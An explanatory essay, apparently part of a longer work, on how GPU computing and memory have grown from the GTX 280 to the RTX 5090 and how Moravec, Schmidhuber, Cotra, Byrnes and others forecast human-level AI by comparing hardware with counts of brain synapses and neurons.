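Between the GTX 280 and the RTX 5090, the speed of 32-bit arithmetic grew by a larger factor than the number of transistors. Nearly all of the gain came from the number of cores, which rose 91-fold, from 240 to 21,760. The clock rate, which sets how many steps a core takes per second, less than doubled, from 1.3 to 2.4 GHz.

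Clock rates used to rise much faster because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Suppose a new generation of chips makes every dimension of a transistor 30 percent smaller. Each transistor then takes up about half the area. Its voltage and its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also fall by 30 percent, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to

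capacitance × voltage² × clock rate = 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

A transistor that takes up half the area and uses half the power produces the same heat per square millimetre, so engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip and run them 40 percent faster without using more power.

This stopped working between about 2005 and 2007. A small current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and the leakage increases sharply as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches. Voltage therefore could not keep falling in step with size. Transistors continued to shrink, but running them much faster would have overheated the chip.

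Both gaming cards came after that change. The RTX 5090 has 50 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the older card, which corresponds to dimensions about seven times smaller. Under Dennard scaling, it would run at about 9 GHz and use roughly 310 watts, but it runs at 2.4 GHz and uses up to 575 watts.

Chip makers began adding cores, which helps a program only if it can divide its work among them. Artificial networks therefore benefited more than most software, and small spiking networks benefited less.

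### Huang's law

In 2018, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's graphics processors were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, while Moore's law would have predicted only a tenfold gain. People call this faster pace Huang's law. A 25-fold gain in five years means a doubling about every 13 months. Huang's tenfold figure assumes the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, since doubling every two years gives only a 5.7-fold gain in five years.

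In 2024, Nvidia presented faster growth, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. It compared the P100 of 2016, which runs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, which runs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Processors usually run about twice as fast each time the number of bits halves, so the change from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four. The B200 also reaches its figure only when the program can skip half of the weights because they are zero, which adds another factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Much of that gain came from tensor cores, which the P100 did not have, and from joining two chips in one processor.

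The technology journalist Joel Hruska argued in 2020 that Huang's law did not exist, because Nvidia's gains depended on the smaller transistors that Moore's law describes and because it was too early to call a few years of progress a law. Epoch AI also found the 2018 version "strongly overstated" for the 470 processors it studied. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the 2024 version relies on only five processors and mixes different precisions. Their highest estimate, which also assumes that programs can skip zeros, is 73 percent growth a year, compared with 138 percent for Huang's law.

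Lower precision does make real networks faster, so Huang's law has some value as a description of the past. By the same approach, the RTX 5090's 4-bit speed is about 2,700 times the GTX 280's 32-bit speed, a doubling every 1.5 years. The trend is less reliable for predicting the future because it depends on one-time gains. It also leaves out memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Data centres now compete with gamers for memory chips and processors. NVIDIA earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 93 percent of its total revenue. Memory makers have good reason to supply data centres first, and prices for GDDR memory rose sharply during the year. In July, *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported higher prices for both companies' cards and stockpiling by shops.

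The shortage may already have delayed gaming cards with more memory. Replacing a card's 2 GB memory chips with 3 GB chips would raise its capacity by half. Nvidia's planned RTX 50 Super cards use the 3 GB chips, but each costs two to three times as much as a 2 GB chip, according to *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026). Each gigabyte therefore costs 1.3 to 2 times as much, although larger chips would normally make it cheaper. With sixteen 3 GB chips, a card like the RTX 5090 would have 48 GB, enough for 96 billion 4-bit weights.

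Memory costs alone do not explain the price of the RTX 5090. In August, Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, put GDDR7 memory at $20 per module and the card at over $5,100 in South Korea. If a module is one 2 GB chip, the card's 16 chips cost about $320. Higher charges for making processors also contributed, but demand for the card was probably more important. Companies were buying RTX 5090s in bulk for AI servers, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). By September, the cheapest US listings were above $5,000.

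Supply may shrink further. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, reported rumours that Nvidia was ending production of the RTX 5090 to save its chips for AI workstations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* mentions a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 as a possible new top gaming card. The top gaming card in production would then have only as much memory as the top card of 2020.

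*Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) cites a separate, unconfirmed report that Nvidia cut its supply of gaming processors by 20 to 30 percent from November to January. It was unclear whether the cut applied outside China. Some manufacturers were reportedly steering distributors towards the RTX 3050 and 3060, which are several years old.

The shortage has changed the price of capacity more than the capacity of the card. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered about ten times as much memory per dollar as the GTX 280. At $5,000, it offers about four times as much, equivalent to a doubling every nine years since 2008.

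## Forecasts of human-level AI from connection counts

Several researchers have extended growth rates like these to find the year in which a computer will match the human brain. Some readers take that year as a forecast of human-level AI. In its simplest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The brain has about N connections.
2. A simulated connection does the work of a biological one.
3. Affordable hardware will hold N connections by year T.
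4. A network with enough connections, trained with known methods, will be about as capable as a person.

If all four are true, human-level AI should arrive by about year T. Few forecasters have defended this exact argument. Some counted operations or neurons instead of connections, and most doubted that hardware alone would be enough.

### Schmidhuber's forecast

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group trained digit-recognising networks on the GTX 280, gave the clearest version of this forecast in 2017. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that the human cortex has more than 15 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. That makes 150 trillion, which he rounded down to "more than 100,000 billion". The largest LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which process speech, text and other sequences and which Schmidhuber helped invent, had about a billion connections.

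The gap was therefore 100,000-fold, or five factors of ten. Schmidhuber also wrote that computers become ten times faster per dollar every five years, a trend he traced back to Konrad Zuse's program-controlled computer of 1941. At that rate, closing the gap would take 25 years. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he gave the date as 2041 and said that the larger networks would then cost the same as networks did at the time of the interview.

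Schmidhuber accepted the first three premises and added that electronic connections would be much faster than biological ones. He was more careful about the fourth. He told BCG that larger networks would produce many superhuman results even without new algorithms, but he wrote in Scientific American that an LSTM is not sufficient for "a true AI" because it needs a teacher to supply the right answers. He expected a true AI to invent its own goals and experiments too. His date of 2041 is therefore for brain-sized hardware, and he gave no date for human-level AI.

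His growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Tenfold growth in five years means a doubling every 18 months, the same as the popular version of Moore's law. The measured rates from the last section are slower:

| Trend | Time for tenfold growth | Time for 100,000-fold growth | Date, starting in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's trend | 5 years | 25 years | 2041 |
| Arithmetic per dollar, 470 graphics processors | 8.17 years | 41 years | 2057 |
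| Memory of top gaming cards, constant precision | 11 years | 55 years | 2071 |
| Memory per dollar of the same cards | 16 years | 81 years | 2097 |

Memory is the better measure because it determines how many separate weights a card can hold. The last row comes closest to "the same price", but it depends on the launch prices of only two expensive cards. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 32 would save three doublings, or about ten years at the third row's pace.

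The forecasts depend less on the number of connections in the brain than on the growth rate. If the brain had a quadrillion synapses instead of 100 trillion, Schmidhuber's date would be only five years later, and the date in the third row 11 years later.

His trend predicts that 100 billion connections in 2026 would cost the same as a billion did in 2016. A billion 32-bit weights take up 4 GB, which a mid-range gaming card had in 2016. A hundred billion weights take up 50 GB even at 4 bits each, and no gaming card has that much memory in late 2026.

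### Moravec's operations per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast two decades earlier, using speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take

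1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The chess computer Deep Blue provided a rough check. It had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat Garry Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that a human champion could apply about a thirtieth of their brainpower to chess.

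Moravec used the number of connections only to estimate the brain's memory. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 terabytes, or one byte for each instruction per second in his estimate of the brain's speed. Computers had kept about the same ratio of memory to speed for decades, so he took the match as support for his estimate.

He expected machines with this much power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was right about speed. The RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 money), performs 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the forecast was still impressively close for one made 27 years ahead.

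Memory has grown more slowly than processing speed. The card has 32 GB, about a three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes Moravec thought a brain needs. If memory kept doubling every 3.3 years, as it has in the past, top gaming cards would take another 38 years to reach that amount. Forecasters who count stored connections would therefore not expect a gaming card to match the brain until the 2060s, even though those who count operations can conclude that one already does.

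Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that machines with the same 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### A textbook's neuron counts

In their 2016 textbook on deep learning, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville plotted the number of neurons in artificial networks since the 1950s. The number doubled about every 2.4 years, and the trend line reaches the human brain's neuron count in 2056. Several of the plotted networks appear in earlier sections, including AlexNet and those of Cireşan, Le and Coates.

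They plotted total neurons because artificial networks no longer clearly lagged behind animals in connections per neuron. Some already had nearly as many connections per neuron as a cat, but even the largest had fewer neurons than a frog's nervous system.

There are about 17 doublings from 2015 to 2056, almost the same as the 16.6 in Schmidhuber's factor of 100,000. The 15-year gap between the two forecasts therefore comes almost entirely from their different growth rates.

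The textbook supports much less of the argument than Schmidhuber did. It describes larger networks as more accurate on more complex tasks, but it does not predict human-level AI in 2056. It also notes that a biological neuron may do more than an artificial one, which would make the real gap larger than the plot suggests.

### Cannell's thousand graphics cards

In 2015, Jacob Cannell thought that a large organisation might soon be able to afford brain-like AI, and estimated that each brain would take about 1,000 graphics cards. A reader pointed out that 150 trillion synapses at 10 billion per card would require 15,000 cards. Cannell replied that an artificial network would not need to copy every synapse, because biological synapses are noisy and redundant. Electronic circuits are also much faster than neurons, so a smaller network could run more steps in sequence.

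The figure of 1,000 cards is an average over many copies. Cannell thought that a realistic network might have 10 trillion connections and update them 100 times a second. A hundred copies would then make

100 × 100 × 10 trillion = 10¹⁷ updates per second

At a trillion updates per second per card, 100 copies would require 100,000 cards, or 1,000 per copy. A single copy on 1,000 cards would run far more slowly because it would lose the benefit of batching. Cannell added that a system of 100,000 cards would be larger than the biggest supercomputers of the time.

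He also tried to include the cost of research. Judging from the history of image-recognition networks, he guessed that researchers would need a million full tests, each equivalent to ten years of an AI's life. At ten card-years per simulated year and $1,000 per card-year, that comes to $100 billion. His other estimate was 1,000 cards per AI, a hundred times as many as he used here. He may have chosen the lower number to allow for early tests on small networks. Using 1,000 cards for every test would raise the cost to $10 trillion.

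One RTX 5090 running at 4-bit precision has a higher peak speed than Cannell's 1,000 cards had together. But 10 trillion weights at 4 bits take up 5 terabytes, so storing one copy would require about 160 of these cards.

### Cotra's training estimate

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to train an AI as well as to run it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her main method had three steps.

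First, she took about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a central estimate for the brain and multiplied it by ten to get 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.

Next, Cotra estimated the number of weights. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per weight in each pass, and 0.1 to 10 passes a second would roughly match the speed of human speech and reactions. So the network would perform between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per weight per second. Cotra chose a value of about 30 and divided the network's total operations per second by it, which gives roughly 300 trillion weights. This is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, but her calculation did not assume one weight per synapse.

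Finally, she calculated the computing for training as

F × H × K × P^α

F is the 10¹⁶ operations per second and P is the number of weights. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. H is the length of one example in seconds, or roughly how long the network acts before it learns whether it did well. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, the median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

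An RTX 5090 running at its full 16-bit speed would take 1.5 billion years to reach even the lowest of these medians. The forecast therefore depends on data centres and how much companies will spend on them.

Cotra combined this method with estimates based on the computing done in a human childhood, the information in the human genome and the computing done by all animal brains during evolution. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The inputs required a lot of judgement, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2 percent with conservative assumptions, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with aggressive ones.

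The table shows how far each forecaster accepted the argument.

| Forecaster | What they compared | Do artificial parts match biological ones? | When is the hardware ready? | Is that enough for human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Instructions per second | Yes, with efficient programs | 2020s | Not at first; rivalry begins by 2050 |
| Cannell | Connections and their speed | Fewer artificial ones would do | Soon after 2015, for a large organisation | Only after much research |
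| Goodfellow and colleagues | Neurons | Perhaps not | 2056 | No forecast |
| Schmidhuber | Connections | Yes, and they are faster | 2041 | For many tasks, but not for "true AI" |
| Cotra | Computing for training | Roughly, with a tenfold penalty | 2052 (median) | Probably, if someone pays for the training |

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected all forecasts of this kind. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing, he wrote, and not knowing one of the other two is enough to ruin a forecast.

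He thinks the missing number can't be taken from the brain, which shows only how much computing evolution needed with its own methods. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. A good designer could use that speed to build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain, though a bad design might need far more.

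Yudkowsky also considered it pointless to predict AGI by matching computers' operations or weights to the brain's. He compared this to making the prediction from power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. In his view, they also use computation too differently.

This comparison goes too far. Moravec's figure came from programs that did part of the retina's job, so he had at least one measurement of how much computing matches a given amount of nerve tissue. That measurement is a weak basis for estimating the whole brain, but it is better than nothing.

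Yudkowsky also objected to the report's dates. Cotra's 2020 median was about 2050, which fit "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. A colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that if human-level AI does arrive in the next couple of decades, "a few decades away" was a reasonable answer for most of the past 40 years.

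The colleague's main reply was that Cotra's calculation gives a soft upper limit on the arrival date, because by the time companies can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Cotra does not assume that the first transformative AI will come from the method in her report, and she writes that her model probably underestimates the long-run chance of such AI because people will find other routes.

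An upper limit of this kind is useful only if the brute-force method would work, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of GPT-4. Cotra's colleague thought that something fairly close to the GPT design could succeed. Progress since then supports the colleague's view, although companies also train newer models differently from GPT-3.

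### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

By 2026, most people who follow the field thought a median in the 2050s was much too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examined Cotra's inputs to find out why the estimate was so late. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Cotra's model | Epoch AI's data |
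|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about 12 factors of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in less than 12. When Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's extended version of Cotra's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

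Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computing, so the computing needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure their progress towards it as directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

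Even the unadjusted rate, a halving every 16 months, would have been too low, because it means 1.7-fold growth a year rather than 3.0-fold. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made, and that algorithms improve much faster on the hardest current tasks.

The comparison with the brain mattered less. Alexander writes that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, which assumes a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days, would hardly change the result. He is unsure whether this was due to good method or luck.

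*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) treats the cancelling as a bad sign. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly offset one another. With five such inputs, the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. Averaging does not help if some of the inputs are irrelevant to the question. In Cotra's evolutionary estimate, over 90 percent of the computing took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and according to the essay there is no reason to think their nervous systems are relevant to how hard AI is to build.

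One of Alexander's readers, David Schneider-Joseph, found a similar problem in the adjustment for the brain's greater efficiency. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, he pointed out that Cotra had compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

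The two sides also disagree about what the error means for Yudkowsky's argument. Alexander notes that no completely new approach has replaced deep learning, and that progress has been fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. The critical essay replies that newer models improved partly by using more computation when answering questions, which Cotra's model left out. The least accurate input was the growth of knowledge about algorithms, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could plot. Cotra's model included this growth but had no reliable estimate of it.

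### The forecasts in late 2026

AI can now do some things that very few people can. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they are not yet human-level at everything. The AI Futures team, forecasters whom Alexander cites, guessed that AI would have to handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement.

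The companies with the strongest models do not disclose how many weights those models have. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* includes a figure of 1 to 2 trillion weights for GPT-5, which a chatbot guessed from the model's price and speed.

Developers of open models publish the models' sizes, and the largest have on the order of a trillion weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. The French company Mistral released the trillion-weight Large 4 in October 2026. A trillion weights is 1 percent of Schmidhuber's figure for the cortex and about 0.3 percent of the number Cotra expected transformative AI to need. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights would fill the memory of about 16 RTX 5090s.

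The largest networks grew faster than Schmidhuber's trend predicted, even though hardware prices fell more slowly than it predicted, because companies spent far more on each network. These networks grew a thousandfold, from his billion connections in 2016 to a trillion weights in 2026, while the trend predicted a hundredfold increase.

If the best models are similar in size to open ones, AI reached expert level in parts of mathematics and programming with about a hundredth as many connections as the brain. Anyone who expected such results only from brain-sized networks would have predicted them decades too late. The claim that 100 trillion connections would be enough for everything people can do remains untested, because no developer has disclosed a fully trained network of that size.

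## Whether one weight can stand for one synapse

Comparing a trillion weights with 100 trillion synapses assumes that a weight does about the same work as a synapse. It also assumes that the number of synapses in a brain is known, but published counts differ by a factor of ten or more. Estimates of how many weights it takes to replace a synapse differ even more, because a synapse can do things a weight cannot but is idle nearly all the time.

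### Counting human synapses

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so researchers count the synapses in a tiny block of tissue. They cut the block into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found 449 synapses in a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. That is about 2.5 synapses per cubic micrometre. For the cortex, Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, give a density of about 0.5 per cubic micrometre, a fifth as high.

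One can get the total number of synapses by multiplying their density by the volume of tissue, or the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. The human cortex has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, and the whole brain has about 86 billion neurons.

| Calculation | Synapses |
|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's 15 billion cortical neurons × 10,000 | 150 trillion |
| Volume of the cortex × cortical density | 250 trillion |
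| Ten times Golosio and colleagues' estimate for the Leonardo supercomputer | 350 trillion |
| All 86 billion neurons × 10,000 | 860 trillion |
| Volume of the cortex × density of the rat block | 1,250 trillion |

The two highest figures are probably wrong. The rat block comes from a different region of a much smaller brain. Giving all 86 billion neurons 10,000 synapses each ignores the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and nearly all of these are granule cells that receive only about four inputs each.

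A figure of 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) synapses in the human brain is common. Joseph Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in a 2020 report on the brain's computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traced the upper figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times and treated all neurons like large cortical ones.

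Some estimates are much lower. In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers put the total at 10 trillion, but his other figures contradict this. He gives the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, a quarter of the brain's 86 billion neurons and at least 5,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of more than 100 trillion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) uses a wide range to estimate how much storage a map of all human synapses would need, because published counts still vary so much. 100 trillion is a better round number than 10 trillion, though the true figure may be two or three times higher.

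### How much a synapse can store

Bartol and colleagues wanted to know how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus sit on spines, small bulbs on the branches that receive a neuron's input, and a bigger spine usually means a stronger synapse. Sometimes one neuron's output fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Because both synapses have received the same pulses and belong to the same neuron, they should be equally strong if experience sets their strength. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

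The researchers found ten such pairs in their block and had seven more from two other rats. The spines in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of 8.3 percent. Across the whole block, the largest spine was 60 times the size of the smallest. To tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, each must be roughly 17 percent larger than the one before, so about 26 sizes fit into that range. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂(26) = 4.7 bits.

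Later studies mostly gave lower figures:

- Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a stricter method that does not let neighbouring sizes overlap. They found 24 sizes, give or take five, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.
- Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, studied another part of the rat hippocampus and found 2.7 bits, or 3.7 after half an hour of strengthening by electrical stimulation.
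- Karbowski and Urban used published spine sizes from many mammals, including humans, and found 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area.

Bromer and colleagues' figures are the weakest because their method assumes that a shared history makes synapses alike, and their ten unstimulated pairs showed no sign of this in that region. Those pairs differed in size by as much as random pairs did.

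All these results fall between 2 and 5 bits, close to the 4 bits per weight of a typical model on a gaming card. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that synapses with only a few possible strengths can store about as much as continuously adjustable ones, as long as each neuron does not have too many synapses.

A brain can also store information in the choice of which neurons to connect. If a fraction p of the possible connections exists, that choice holds

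−[p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)] / p

bits per actual connection. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites an estimate of 6 percent for one pathway in the mouse hippocampus, which gives 5.5 bits. In a fully connected artificial layer, p is 1 and the wiring stores nothing. Strength and wiring together would give a synapse about 10 bits, as much as two or three 4-bit weights. This is an upper limit, because a neuron can only form synapses with fibres that pass close to it.

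### How much a neuron computes

A real neuron does more than a unit in an artificial network, because its synapses affect one another before their signals reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London measured the difference in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron.

One artificial unit that could see the last 80 milliseconds of input was enough to predict, to the millisecond, the pulses of a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, the kind of neuron most large spiking simulations use. A detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including the shape of its branches and the electrical behaviour of its membrane, required a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units. That network explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. The journal version published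 a year later, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

Most of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors, which let current through only if the membrane around them is already excited. Synapses that are active together therefore have a much larger effect when they are close to each other than when they are far apart. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough to reproduce its output.

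According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so the network uses about 7,200 parameters per synapse. If every synapse in the brain needed that many, one weight would fall far short of replacing one synapse, and an artificial equivalent of the brain would have nearly 10¹⁸ weights.

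Most of the 9.2 million parameters were needed only because the network was poorly suited to the task. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated neuron equally well with about 8,000 parameters, or six per synapse. A convolutional network has no memory, so it has to work out the neuron's current state from a long record of past inputs. Spieler and colleagues instead gave their model about 20 internal values that fade over time, much as a neuron's voltage does, and had it add up the inputs from groups of neighbouring synapses before combining the totals.

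Six may still be too high or too low. Both groups imitated a simulation rather than recordings from a living cell, and they tested it on artificial input. A neuron may be able to perform computations that the brain never uses. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the research centre where Beniaguev worked, describes this as a question for future work.

Complex neurons seem to be useful, at least in small artificial networks. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from these model neurons and trained them to predict text from Wikipedia. They kept the total number of parameters fixed and varied how many went into each neuron. The best networks fell between those with many simple neurons and those with a few very complex ones. Quadrupling the total changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 internal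 values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. A count of connections leaves out the parameters inside these neurons, although adding some of them improved the results more than adding connections would have.

### Why a synapse may do less than a weight

Synapses are rarely active. Carlsmith assumed that the average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 pulses a second, far below the 100 that Holler assumed three decades earlier. An RTX 5090 running a dense language model that fills its memory can use each weight up to 56 times a second, which is 56 to 560 times as often as the average synapse receives a pulse by Carlsmith's estimate.

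Synapses are also unreliable. When a pulse arrives, the synapse may release no chemical at all, and the receiving neuron then gets no signal. If the chance of release is q, the number of pulses needed to measure the strength of a synapse to within a relative error e is

(1 − q) / (q × e²)

A synapse that responds to one pulse in ten would need 1,306 pulses to convey its strength with the 8.3 percent precision that Bartol and colleagues found, which would take 22 minutes at one pulse a second. One that responds to half of them would need 145 pulses, or about two and a half minutes. A synapse may well store 4.7 bits, but a single pulse conveys much less than that to the next neuron, whereas a computer reads a stored weight exactly every time.

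Many synapses probably store the same information. The brain's visual cortex cannot share weights as AlexNet does, so each small patch has to learn to detect edges separately. Byrnes gives this as the clearest case of the brain having far more synapses than information, but notes that the main visual area is only part of the cortex. Some of the duplication may protect the brain against noise and dying neurons, a protection that a computer does not need.

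### Byrnes's argument for one gaming card

In January 2023, Byrnes asked what hardware could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people had known how to build one for a few years. He thought it 75 percent likely that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run it at human speed.

Byrnes began with Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 pulses a second and by 1 to 100 operations per pulse to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes chose 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per pulse, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

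He called 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound, because a program can do what the brain does without simulating neurons. To multiply two numbers, a laptop can use its own multiplication circuit, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator, which is vastly slower. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while programs that only had to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs.

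He then estimated how much the cortex remembers. He guessed that about a tenth of it stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts, and that GPT-3 would fit into 100 GB and held 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies about 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, 10 GB is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

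The last issue was bandwidth. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it could read through 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes doubted that thinking requires even that much reading, since people often fail to remember something until a hint reminds them of it.

The memory estimate is the weakest of the three. One commenter objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything needed for human-level language. Another cited Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. In 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB but kept his conclusion. An AI that needed 100 GB would not fit into the RTX 4090's 24 GB, and the card could read through 100 GB only ten times a second.

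### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, whose 2015 estimate was about 1,000 cards per brain, answered in the comments. He agreed that 10¹⁴ synaptic pulses per second was the better estimate, but argued that a graphics card could not process them anywhere near its advertised speed.

A card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Cannell wrote that at least nine in ten possible connections are missing even between nearby neurons in the cortex. A full table would have to include these missing connections as zeros, so it would need 10¹⁵ entries. Updating them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's upper bound.

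Skipping the zeros saves arithmetic, but the card still has to fetch a weight for each pulse. At one byte per weight, 10¹⁴ pulses a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read 10¹². One brain-sized network would therefore need about 100 cards for bandwidth alone.

Even this is too low for a network that stores all its connections. A hundred RTX 4090s have 2.4 terabytes of memory, but 10¹⁴ one-byte weights take up 100 terabytes, enough to fill about 4,200 cards. Measured speeds also support Cannell. In the fastest spiking simulation described earlier, an RTX 4090 delivered about 3.5 billion pulses per second to synapses. At that rate, 10¹⁴ deliveries a second would need nearly 30,000 cards. However, launch delays slowed that small network, and a larger one might use the card more efficiently.

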